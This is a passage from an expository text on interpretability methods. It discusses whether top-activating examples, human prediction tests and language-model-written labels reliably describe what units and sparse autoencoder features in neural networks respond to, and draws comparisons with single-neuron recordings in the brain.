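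A unit might respond to exactly what its label describes even if many random directions also have coherent top inputs, so the control doesn't show that the label is false. The top inputs for a random direction can also reflect something it responds to, because the direction is a mixture of whatever the layer represents. Suppose a layer has a unit for dogs, with activations up to 10, and a unit for cars, with activations up to 5. A direction with weights of 0.6 on dogs and 0.8 on cars has an activation of up to 6 on photographs of dogs and 4 on photographs of cars. If there are plenty of dogs in the pool, the top ten photographs will all show dogs, even though the direction responds to cars as well. Stricter controls replace the trained network or the SAE with a random one.

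Szegedy and colleagues noted that their own method of inspecting top images gives some insight into how a network groups a particular set of inputs but does not explain its behaviour on other inputs.

### Cells in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem with fewer inputs, because they can show a patient or an animal only so many pictures. The best-known example is a cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. They began each search by showing about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, objects and buildings. In a later session they showed three to eight versions of each picture that had produced a response.

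In one patient, a cell in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired at all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own. It responded weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other women dressed as Catwoman. A shared colour or shape could not explain responses to such varied inputs. The researchers had deliberately varied the pictures' appearance, so these responses support a label more strongly than responses to ten similar photographs would.

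In a third recording, a small group of cells responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, and the cells also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", so the researchers treated the two buildings as one landmark. The patient's report helped them find this category, which was not obvious from the pictures alone. Without it, an observer might have mislabelled the group "white buildings with curved roofs".

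Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that each cell represents just one thing. Eight of the 51 cells or small groups with this kind of response fired for two different people or objects. The researchers had also tested only a tiny part of what the patients could recognise. Finding a picture that activated a cell in such a short search suggests that many other pictures would have too. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the first cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so the series may describe what the cell responds to better than Aniston does.

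Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned this warning into a calculation. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all the things a person can recognise that would activate a cell. Suppose the researchers show $S$ pictures and the cell responds to $s$ of them. If every value of $\alpha$ is equally plausible beforehand, its probability density afterwards is

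$$f(\alpha \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,\alpha^{s}(1-\alpha)^{S-s}$$

If a cell responds to 1 picture out of 100, the most likely share of things it responds to overall is 1 per cent, and the average over all possible values is about 2 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, the cell would respond to 100 of the 10,000 things somebody might recognise.

Waydo and colleagues extended the method to many cells recorded at once, because cells that never responded are also informative. They applied it to 1,425 cells or groups of cells from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With a strict definition of a response, the average estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.54 per cent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, a typical cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

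A cell like that would usually look as if it responded to a single thing, such as one celebrity, even though it had dozens of other triggers. With $\alpha$ at 0.54 per cent and 88 pictures of different things, the cell has a 62 per cent chance of responding to none of them and a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one. So of the cells that respond at all, nearly four in five would respond to just one picture.

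The estimate assumes that all cells are equally selective, but on that assumption the model predicts about 16 responsive cells or groups in an average session, and the recordings had about 8. Some of the unresponsive ones may not represent objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of them, the estimate rose to 0.9 per cent. However, the true share could be lower, because the patients saw mostly familiar people and places, which may activate more cells than unfamiliar ones, and because electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire. The cells may also signal that something is familiar or recent, rather than what it is. In that case, each might respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking.

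### Face cells and objects that are not faces

Macaque monkeys have cells that respond more to faces than to other objects, and researchers have studied these cells almost entirely by showing the monkeys faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues, in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, analysed the cells' responses to hundreds of other objects. The strength of these responses varied from object to object, and how a cell ranked the objects helped to predict how strongly it preferred faces. The responses to objects also provided information about the cell's preferences that responses to faces alone did not. Simple properties such as colour and roundness did not account for the relationship.

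Other experiments point to some of the properties that activate face cells. According to Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman, these cells also respond in part to clocks, fruit and single eyes. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of everyday objects in which people see a face. Face cells responded to these photographs too, but mostly to the parts that stood in for eyes, even without a face-like arrangement, whereas people relied mainly on the arrangement of the parts. An observer who saw only the images that activated the cells would probably have concluded that they respond to faces, including imaginary ones.

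"Face" may still be a good label for part of what these cells do. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and followed the cells' responses over time. They described each image by 60 properties taken from AlexNet. For each cell, they found the direction in that space along which its response rose most, separately for faces and objects. If a cell encodes faces and objects in the same way, the two directions should match.

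In one face region, the directions along which cells responded to faces and objects were similar only between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, when both pointed towards faces. The direction for faces then changed, and in 62 per cent of the cells it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between individual faces. Neither change happened with objects. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first detect a face and then help to tell it from others.

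This result partly supports Vinken and colleagues, since the early response follows a rule that applies to all objects. However, testing only objects would have been misleading about the later response, as testing only faces had been about the earlier one. The reversal in time need not occur in an image classifier that passes information forward once, because each of its units has one activation per image. When Shi and colleagues ran their analysis on AlexNet's own units, the directions for faces and objects were correlated.

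### The weaker activations

The study of face cells used weak responses that a list of top inputs would have left out. Researchers can do the same with a network by sampling inputs across a feature's whole range of activations. These inputs are usually more varied than the top ones.

Anthropic did this in 2023 for an SAE feature in a small language model. The feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, which a program can recognise without human judgement. Arabic made up only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text but 81 per cent of those that activated the feature. It made up 98 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature strongly, so the top inputs would have looked consistent. Among tokens that barely activated the feature, the share was 25 per cent. That is still nearly 200 times the share in the training text, but three out of four weak activations were on something else.

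In 2024 Anthropic examined features of a much larger model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of this feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A broader label, such as "famous landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge", would cover more of the feature's activation range. Both features were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often weak activations fit a feature's label.

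Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested many units and directions across their whole range of activation. In place of human observers, they used a program that was given images that strongly activated a unit and had to pick which of two new images also did. It picked the new image that was more similar to one of the examples. The program became less accurate when both the examples and the new images came from closer to the middle of the unit's range. It was more accurate for directions found by grouping similar activations than for single units at every level of activation, but its accuracy for these directions also fell toward the middle of the range.

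The same happened when Klindt and colleagues analysed Vinken and colleagues' recordings of 449 sites in the monkey brain. Directions that combined several sites had clearer top images than the individual sites, including groups of faces, keyboard keys and round objects. Klindt and colleagues therefore agree that top images describe a single cell incompletely, but think they are more informative about combinations of cells. However, the program is an imperfect substitute for people. Its agreement with their choices reached at most 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it matched them well only for the earlier layers of the network tested.

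How much weak activations matter depends on what the label is for. If it is meant to pick out clear cases, such as passages that are definitely about the Golden Gate Bridge, we can ignore activations below some threshold. We can't automatically do this for a functional label, because the network passes weak activations on to later layers too. Each counts for less than a strong activation, but there may be many more of them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on 10 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on 200 other tokens. The bridge tokens make up about 5 per cent of the active tokens and 44 per cent of the total activation. Whether "the bridge" is a good description of the feature depends on which percentage is relevant, and even when measured by total activation, more than half comes from other tokens.

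Some weak activations may not represent anything. If features share units, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, one feature can raise another's activation slightly just because their directions overlap. Someone who tried to make the label cover every weak activation would then be describing this interference. Reading more examples can't show whether a weak activation is meaningful, since that depends partly on what the network does with it.

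### Broader pools and narrower units

One reply to the BERT experiment is that its collections were too narrow and its units too ordinary. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, make this case for what they call next-token neurons, which help a language model to predict one particular word. They found these units from the network's weights, without looking at any inputs. A unit $i$ scores highly if its output weights $w_i$ point in the same direction as the network's internal representation $e_t$ of some token $t$:

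$$s_i = \max_t \; w_i \cdot e_t$$

Neo and colleagues studied several language models. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 highest-scoring units in each of the last five layers. They searched 10,000 texts from the Pile, which combines books, computer code, academic papers and other sources, and kept the 20 that activated each unit most. They argue that this method may avoid the illusion because a unit that predicts "go" should do so in any kind of text, and because a pattern that holds across several kinds of text is more likely to be general. They report counts for 50 sets of top inputs. Every set came from at least two of the Pile's component collections, and most came from four or more.

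This is a reasonable defence of the units they chose. The label "predicts 'go'" comes from the weights, so changing the input pool can't turn it into "predicts 'stop'". But the weights do not show when the unit becomes active. Neo and colleagues found that one part of the network activated a unit for the word "number" in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another part activated it in phrases about telephone or passport numbers. An observer who saw only music journalism might label the unit "chart positions", but the broader pool helped to reveal both uses.

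They did not rank each component collection separately and compare the lists, which would have tested directly whether the illusion had gone. They also point out that it could still occur if a unit reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, since the top 20 might then all come from there. They looked only at strong activations. Their argument covers a small, carefully selected group of units and does not extend to units in the middle of a network that have no obvious connection with any word.

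SAE features should be less prone to the illusion than the units in the BERT experiment. Sorting a collection by a BERT unit always produces a top ten, even if nothing in the collection has much to do with what the unit represents. An SAE feature has an activation of exactly zero on most inputs, so an unsuitable collection may produce no list at all, which is more informative than a misleading one. Researchers also usually record an SAE feature's activation at each token, so they can see which word activated it, while Bolukbasi and colleagues had only one activation per sentence.

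However, an SAE also depends on the collection of text it learns its features from. An SAE trained only on chess games would probably learn features for openings and captures, even if the network used the same directions for something broader in ordinary prose. Looking for top inputs in more chess games would confirm the chess labels. A fair test would rank each feature's activations separately in several collections, including some the SAE was not trained on, and compare the weak activations as well as the strong ones.

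## Whether people can predict a unit's response from its top images

A label can correctly describe a feature's top images and still fail to predict how the feature responds to other images. To test for this, researchers show people the top images and ask them to predict the response to new ones. Most of these experiments have used single units of image classifiers.

In the usual version, one side of the screen shows nine images that activate a unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that doesn't, and the participant tries to pick the first kind. The participant doesn't have to put the pattern into words. Guessing gives the right answer 50 per cent of the time.

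Asking people to predict a unit's response measures their understanding better than asking whether its top images look meaningful, because their predictions can be checked against the unit's actual response. In the BERT experiment, annotators found patterns even in the top sentences for random directions. A mistaken pattern can lead people to choose the wrong new image, but only if it favours a different image from the correct pattern.

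### Natural and synthesised images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) to measure how much synthesised images help people, with photographs as a simple baseline. Ten people took part in the first experiment, which used units from many layers of Inception-V1. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time after seeing synthesised images, 92 per cent after seeing photographs, and close to 50 per cent without any example images. So synthesised images help in practice, although the theorems about them guarantee very little. With photographs, people were also more confident when they were right, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

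A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the images shown. Given one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people scored 73 per cent with a photograph and 64 per cent with a synthesised image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthesised images. Experience with neural networks made no detectable difference. The units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially clear were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

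The test images were photographs too, which may have given the photographs an advantage over synthesised images. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units respond to natural images. This is a good reason to prefer photographs when writing a predictive label, but it doesn't show that photographs reveal more about what causes the response. If a unit responds to fur and its top photographs all show dogs on grass, a participant could choose a new photograph because it also shows grass. A participant who had seen only a synthesised image of fur couldn't rely on the grass.

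Participants also rated how well the synthesised images seemed to explain the unit's top photographs. The ratings varied widely between participants and were neutral on average, even though they usually chose correctly. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. People can evidently match images without being able to say what the images have in common.

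### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which matching the whole scene doesn't help. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. For example, if the unit responds to a dog's eyes, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the lawn.

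Five groups of 50 people took part online. Those who first saw synthesised images were right 68 per cent of the time (67 in the detailed results). The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored 66 to 67 per cent. The group that saw no example images scored 60 per cent.

People without examples could beat chance because some patches are more likely to matter than others, whatever the unit. For example, a classifier's units are more likely to respond to an animal than to a patch of blue sky. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would have scored about 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast. People were right 60 per cent of the time without examples and 68 per cent with synthesised images. The images therefore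 raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, not the 18 that a comparison with chance would suggest, and prevented about one mistake in five.

Synthesised images were no more useful than photographs here, although they should have been if they helped people to isolate the cause of a response, as Olah and colleagues intend. The test may be too crude to show a small advantage, since a square that covers a dog's eye can also cover much of its face. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the mistakes came from pairs with similar activations. Carelessness explains few of the mistakes, because two of the researchers who took the test scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

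### Larger and newer networks

A larger network has more units, so its features might share them less, which could make each unit easier to predict. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters, in GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), to 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each unit.

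People scored about 80 per cent on every network when given photographs as examples. Most of the differences between networks could be due to chance, and none of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthesised images in every network where the researchers tested both. Adversarial training made synthesised images more helpful, but photographs still helped more.

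### How the test pair sets the score

The score of 80 per cent was for test images from the two extremes of each unit's ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme test images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation, but still took the example images from the top. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, which is about 500th place in a pool of 50,000 images. With synthesised images as the examples, accuracy on the harder pairs fell close to chance. The units that people predicted best on the easy pairs were not reliably the ones they predicted best on the hard pairs.

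The harder test might be unfair if a unit responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars, because seeing pictures of dogs wouldn't help people predict its response to cars. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that the distribution of each unit's activations is smooth and has only one peak. This doesn't rule out a mixture, since the activations for dogs and cars could overlap enough to form a single peak. In any case, people who can't predict a unit's moderate activations have learned only about its strongest responses.

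A correct choice also doesn't show that the participant and the unit respond to the same property. Let $a(x)$ be the unit's activation on image $x$, and $g(x)$ how well the participant thinks the image fits the examples. The participant chooses correctly between $q_1$ and $q_2$ whenever

$$\bigl(g(q_1) - g(q_2)\bigr)\bigl(a(q_1) - a(q_2)\bigr) > 0$$

This condition requires only that the participant and the unit rank the two images in the same order. The imaginary units for fur, grass and both together show the consequence. Suppose someone sees their shared top images and looks for furry animals in the test pairs:

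| Test pair | Participant chooses | Fur unit prefers | Grass unit prefers | Fur-and-grass unit prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in a meadow, car in a car park | sheep | sheep | sheep | sheep |
| Dog on snow, empty lawn | dog | dog | lawn | neither |

On pairs like the first, this person would score 100 per cent for all three units despite being right about only one of them. Taking test images from opposite ends of a ranking tends to produce such pairs, because those images usually differ in every feature that accompanies the unit's response. Choosing images with closer activations makes the test harder, but it distinguishes between two labels only if they would lead the person to choose different images.

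A high score still shows that a participant has learned from the examples how to rank new images from the same pool. This may be enough for a label meant to predict the unit's response in clear cases. A low score is harder to interpret, because the unit may have no simple pattern or the participant may have missed it.

### A program in place of the participants

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar images look, using a similarity measure that other researchers had fitted to human judgements.

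Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test image $q$ and a set of example images $E$. The program first calculates how much more the test image resembles the strongly activating examples, $E^+$, than the weakly activating ones, $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

It then estimates the probability of choosing the strongly activating test image, $q^+$, over the weakly activating one, $q^-$:

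$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, mapping 0 to one half, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability moves away from one half. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. Then $\Delta$ is 0.3 for $q^+$ and −0.1 for $q^-$, so the program gives the correct image the higher probability. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 test pairs.

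The program's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.98 when averaged by network and at 0.80 for individual units, where even a perfect program would reach only 0.82 because each unit had only about 30 answers. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to choose units that people had not judged before, taking the 42 it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks. The 236 new participants did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest, with earlier results for random units in between.

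The program uses only visual resemblance, with no hypothesis about what a unit represents. Since it predicts people's scores almost as well as the data allow, people score well mostly on units whose strongly activating images look alike and differ visibly from the weakly activating ones. People may still reason about concepts when they choose, but their scores alone are not enough to establish this.

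Zimmermann and colleagues ran the program on more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Each network's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The study with people had found no such relation when the examples were photographs, but it covered only nine networks.

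They also followed one network through training. Its score rose steeply during the first pass through the training images and then declined as its classifications became more accurate. They suggest that training first produces detectors for simple properties such as colour and later replaces them with more complex ones. The units scored above chance even before training, when the weights were random, apparently because many of them depended on colour.

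### Learned directions and single units

If several features share a unit, a direction that separates them should have more uniform top images and be easier to predict. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with people. They started from 80 units in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each unit they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used them to learn ten directions in the unit's layer:

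$$A \approx Z D^{\top}$$

Each row of $A$ is the layer's state for one input, each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how much of each direction the state contains. No entry may be negative, so the method can only build states by adding directions. They kept the one of the ten directions that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. One group of participants then took the two-choice test on the original units, and another took it on the learned directions.

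Colin and colleagues also noticed that participants could pass the test by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show monkeys and one of the test images shows a monkey, a participant can reject that image without knowing what the unit responds to. In their second and third experiments, they therefore took the weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones, or from broader categories that included them.

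| Network | Categories of the weak examples | Learned directions | Single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | not matched | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 | matched | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG-16 | matched | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People predicted the responses of learned directions better than those of units in all three experiments. Directions also became easier to predict in deeper layers, while units showed no clear trend. According to a gradient-based estimate, the directions affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the units did, so the researchers hadn't just picked directions that had little effect on the outputs.

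These results support looking beyond single units, but they don't show that each direction represents one thing. The researchers learned the directions from a unit's own top photographs and kept one that was strong in many of them. Such a direction may just point towards a cluster of similar photographs, which is how directions in BERT can produce coherent lists of sentences. The experiments didn't include a comparison with random directions, which would help show whether this matters. Colin and colleagues also looked through their trials and concluded that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

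Other learned directions may not have the same advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues used their program to compare SAE features with the original units and found no systematic difference. That comparison was exploratory and used different methods for finding directions, so it doesn't contradict the results with people.

### Pointing to the feature

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination can inflate scores in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs reveal little about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored about 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches).

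In the study of nine networks, people scored about 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, the gains are 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. People do learn from the strong examples, but a difference of a few points between networks may come from how easily people can eliminate the wrong image.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong image. Participants saw a synthesised image for an SAE feature, nine of the feature's top photographs, and heat maps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers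 from 377 people about features of six vision transformers. Two of the models were trained to classify labelled photographs, and the other four were general-purpose models.

The researchers scored each click against a heat map of the new photograph, on a scale where 100 is the hottest point and 50 is a point of average heat. The median score was 86 for the larger of the two classifiers and between 71 and 80 for the general-purpose models. Clicks were more accurate for networks whose features were active in small regions, perhaps because a small region gives people something definite to point to. But the study covered only six networks, so other differences between them could also explain this pattern. The heat maps also only estimate where a feature is active. When the researchers used a second kind of heat map, every score was lower. The larger classifier still came first, but the smaller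 one fell from second to fourth, behind two of the general-purpose models.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose model, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But their clicks were least accurate for those features, and their descriptions varied most from person to person.

Participants had to click somewhere, so the clicking task doesn't test whether they would recognise a photograph in which the feature is inactive. It also can't distinguish between two labels that apply to the same part of a photograph. For example, someone who thinks a fur feature detects dogs will click on the dog and score well.

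## Whether a written label predicts when a feature is active

An SAE for a large language model can have millions of features, too many for people to label one by one, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels. A written label is also easier to test than a person's impression of nine images, because anyone can use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. A label's score depends heavily on which texts the test includes.

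### How a language model writes and grades labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They labelled about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

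1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record each unit's activation on every token.
2. Give GPT-4, a stronger model, the five excerpts with the unit's highest activations, and have it write a label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label and some other excerpts, and have it guess the unit's activation on each token.

The third step is called *simulation*. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses $s_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

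$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, so missing the weak activation lowers it only slightly. If the simulator had predicted the 10 on the fourth token instead, the correlation would have been −0.32.

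Most labels scored poorly, and only about 1,700 units had a score of at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues repeated the scoring with a weaker simulator. GPT-4's labels scored 0.12 on average for random units, and 0.23 for units whose original labels had scored above 0.35. A simpler prompt, which showed the plain text and a list of the tokens that activated the unit most, improved GPT-3.5's labels but made no significant difference to GPT-4's.

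Five of the researchers also rated GPT-4's labels for units in the second group while looking at displays of the units' activations, without knowing which prompt had produced each label. The average rating was between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5 for every prompt. But the activations simulated from these labels had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the units' real activations. A stronger simulator might have done better with the same labels.

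Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a guess for every token. The usual alternative is detection scoring, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A judge model reads the label and a set of texts, only some of which activate the feature, and picks the texts that fit the label. In a companion test called *fuzzing*, the judge sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

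Researchers still use detection and fuzzing as standard scores in 2026, but they no longer have to base labels on existing texts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a language model to write texts that activate a given direction. The model wrote eight texts for each of 512 SAE features it had not trained on, and the best of the eight activated the feature in 89 per cent of cases. In 31 per cent of cases, the best text activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens, so the top inputs found in a collection can fall well short of what would activate a feature most.

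*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to turn a feature's direction into a written label without using example texts. It grades these labels by how well they agree with a filtered set of existing labels, and acknowledges that agreement is not the same as correctness. If the existing labels are too broad, a model that learns to imitate them will score well with labels that are too broad in the same way.

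### Testing the best-scored labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether a high simulation score means a label is right. They randomly chose 300 units that had scored at least 0.8 and treated each unit's label as a claim that the unit activates on every string the label describes and on no others.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers ran these sentences through GPT-2 XL to see whether the unit responded. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent valid, and removed the rest. Separately, they searched a large collection of text for strings that did activate the unit, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

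Let $E$ be the test strings that fit the label and $A$ the test strings that activate the unit. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a unit is labeled "days of the week" and activates on four of the seven days and on four unrelated words. The label's precision is 4/7, or 0.57, its recall is 4/8, or 0.50, and its F1 is 0.53. Huang and colleagues' precision is close to Anthropic's sensitivity, and their recall is close to Anthropic's specificity, because Anthropic's terms describe the feature rather than the label.

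The 300 labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. That means about a third of the strings that fitted a label did not activate its unit, and half of the strings that activated a unit did not fit its label. For example, a unit labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". A unit for colour words responded to "violet" but not to "magenta", and one for reflexive pronouns responded to "themselves" but not to "herself".

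The labels still did much better than labels paired with random units, which had an F1 of zero. The test was also strict. It counted any activation above zero as a response, whereas GPT-4 had written the labels from the five strongest excerpts. Counting only strong activations might have raised the recall, though it could also have lowered the precision. The test also gave every listed phrase the same weight, so an error on a rare word counted as much as an error on a common one. But these labels came from the best-scored 0.6 per cent of units, and the rest would presumably have done worse.

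In the sample, simulation score and F1 were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). But all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to infer much from about how the two are related in general.

Huang and colleagues tried predicting each label with a learned weighted sum of activations from the 16 units whose labels were most similar to it. This raised the F1 to 0.73, but 16 random units from one layer reached 0.69. Most of the gain therefore came from combining more units, whatever their labels were.

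### Why random negatives miss wrong labels

A label can score above 0.8 in simulation and still be wrong about a third of the strings it describes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the excerpts used to compute the score. Each unit had ten excerpts, five that contained its top activations and five chosen at random.

Suppose a label says "the years 2000 and 2001", but the unit activates only on "2000". All five top excerpts contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share $n$ of all excerpts contain it, the probability of this is

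$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the probability that the random sample includes such an excerpt is about 0.5 per cent. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is false. Adding more random excerpts is inefficient, since a 95 per cent chance of including "2001" requires about 3,000. Huang and colleagues' own test detects the error immediately, because half of the strings it takes from the label are "2001".

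Detection scoring has the same weakness if its negatives, the texts that do not activate the feature, are random. Suppose a feature responds to dogs but is labeled "animals". The judge sees ten activating texts about dogs and ten random texts about football, tax and the weather. It accepts the first ten and rejects the rest, so the label gets full marks. If the negatives were about cats and horses instead, the judge would accept all 20 texts and be wrong about half of them. The label "dogs" would get full marks in both tests. EleutherAI also warned that random counterexamples are only weak evidence about a label's precision.

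*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) uses negative examples that resemble the activating sentences. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that these negatives expose biases in existing labeling methods. They also divide each label into separate components, which is meant to help with polysemantic features that a single phrase often describes badly, and refine the labels by exploring a tree of alternatives.

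*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of such labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for SAE features. One feature was labelled as being about web development instructions, but new texts written from that label did not activate it at all. It responded to material about the programming language Dart. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but texts written from that label also failed to activate it. It responded to the verb "Hates" in film titles. Both labels were true of the top inputs but too broad to predict which other texts would activate the features. The paper's remedy is to train the labelling model on feedback about whether texts written from its labels activate the feature.

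A label can also name the wrong kind of property. If phrases such as "therefore" and "let me check" occur mostly where someone is reasoning, a feature that responds to those phrases will have top inputs full of reasoning and could be mislabelled as a reasoning feature. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. It inserted tokens associated with a feature into other texts to see whether the tokens alone would activate it, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that in the settings studied, sparse autoencoders can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning.

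Near misses about cats would show that the label "animals" is too broad for the dog feature, but not that the feature responds only to the word "dog" and never to "spaniel".

### Texts that ought to activate the feature

If a feature stays inactive on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad. The feature may also be unreliable. For example, it might respond to some texts about dogs but not others, with no difference between them that a better label could describe. This is a greater concern for features than for units, because an SAE is only a learned approximation of the network.

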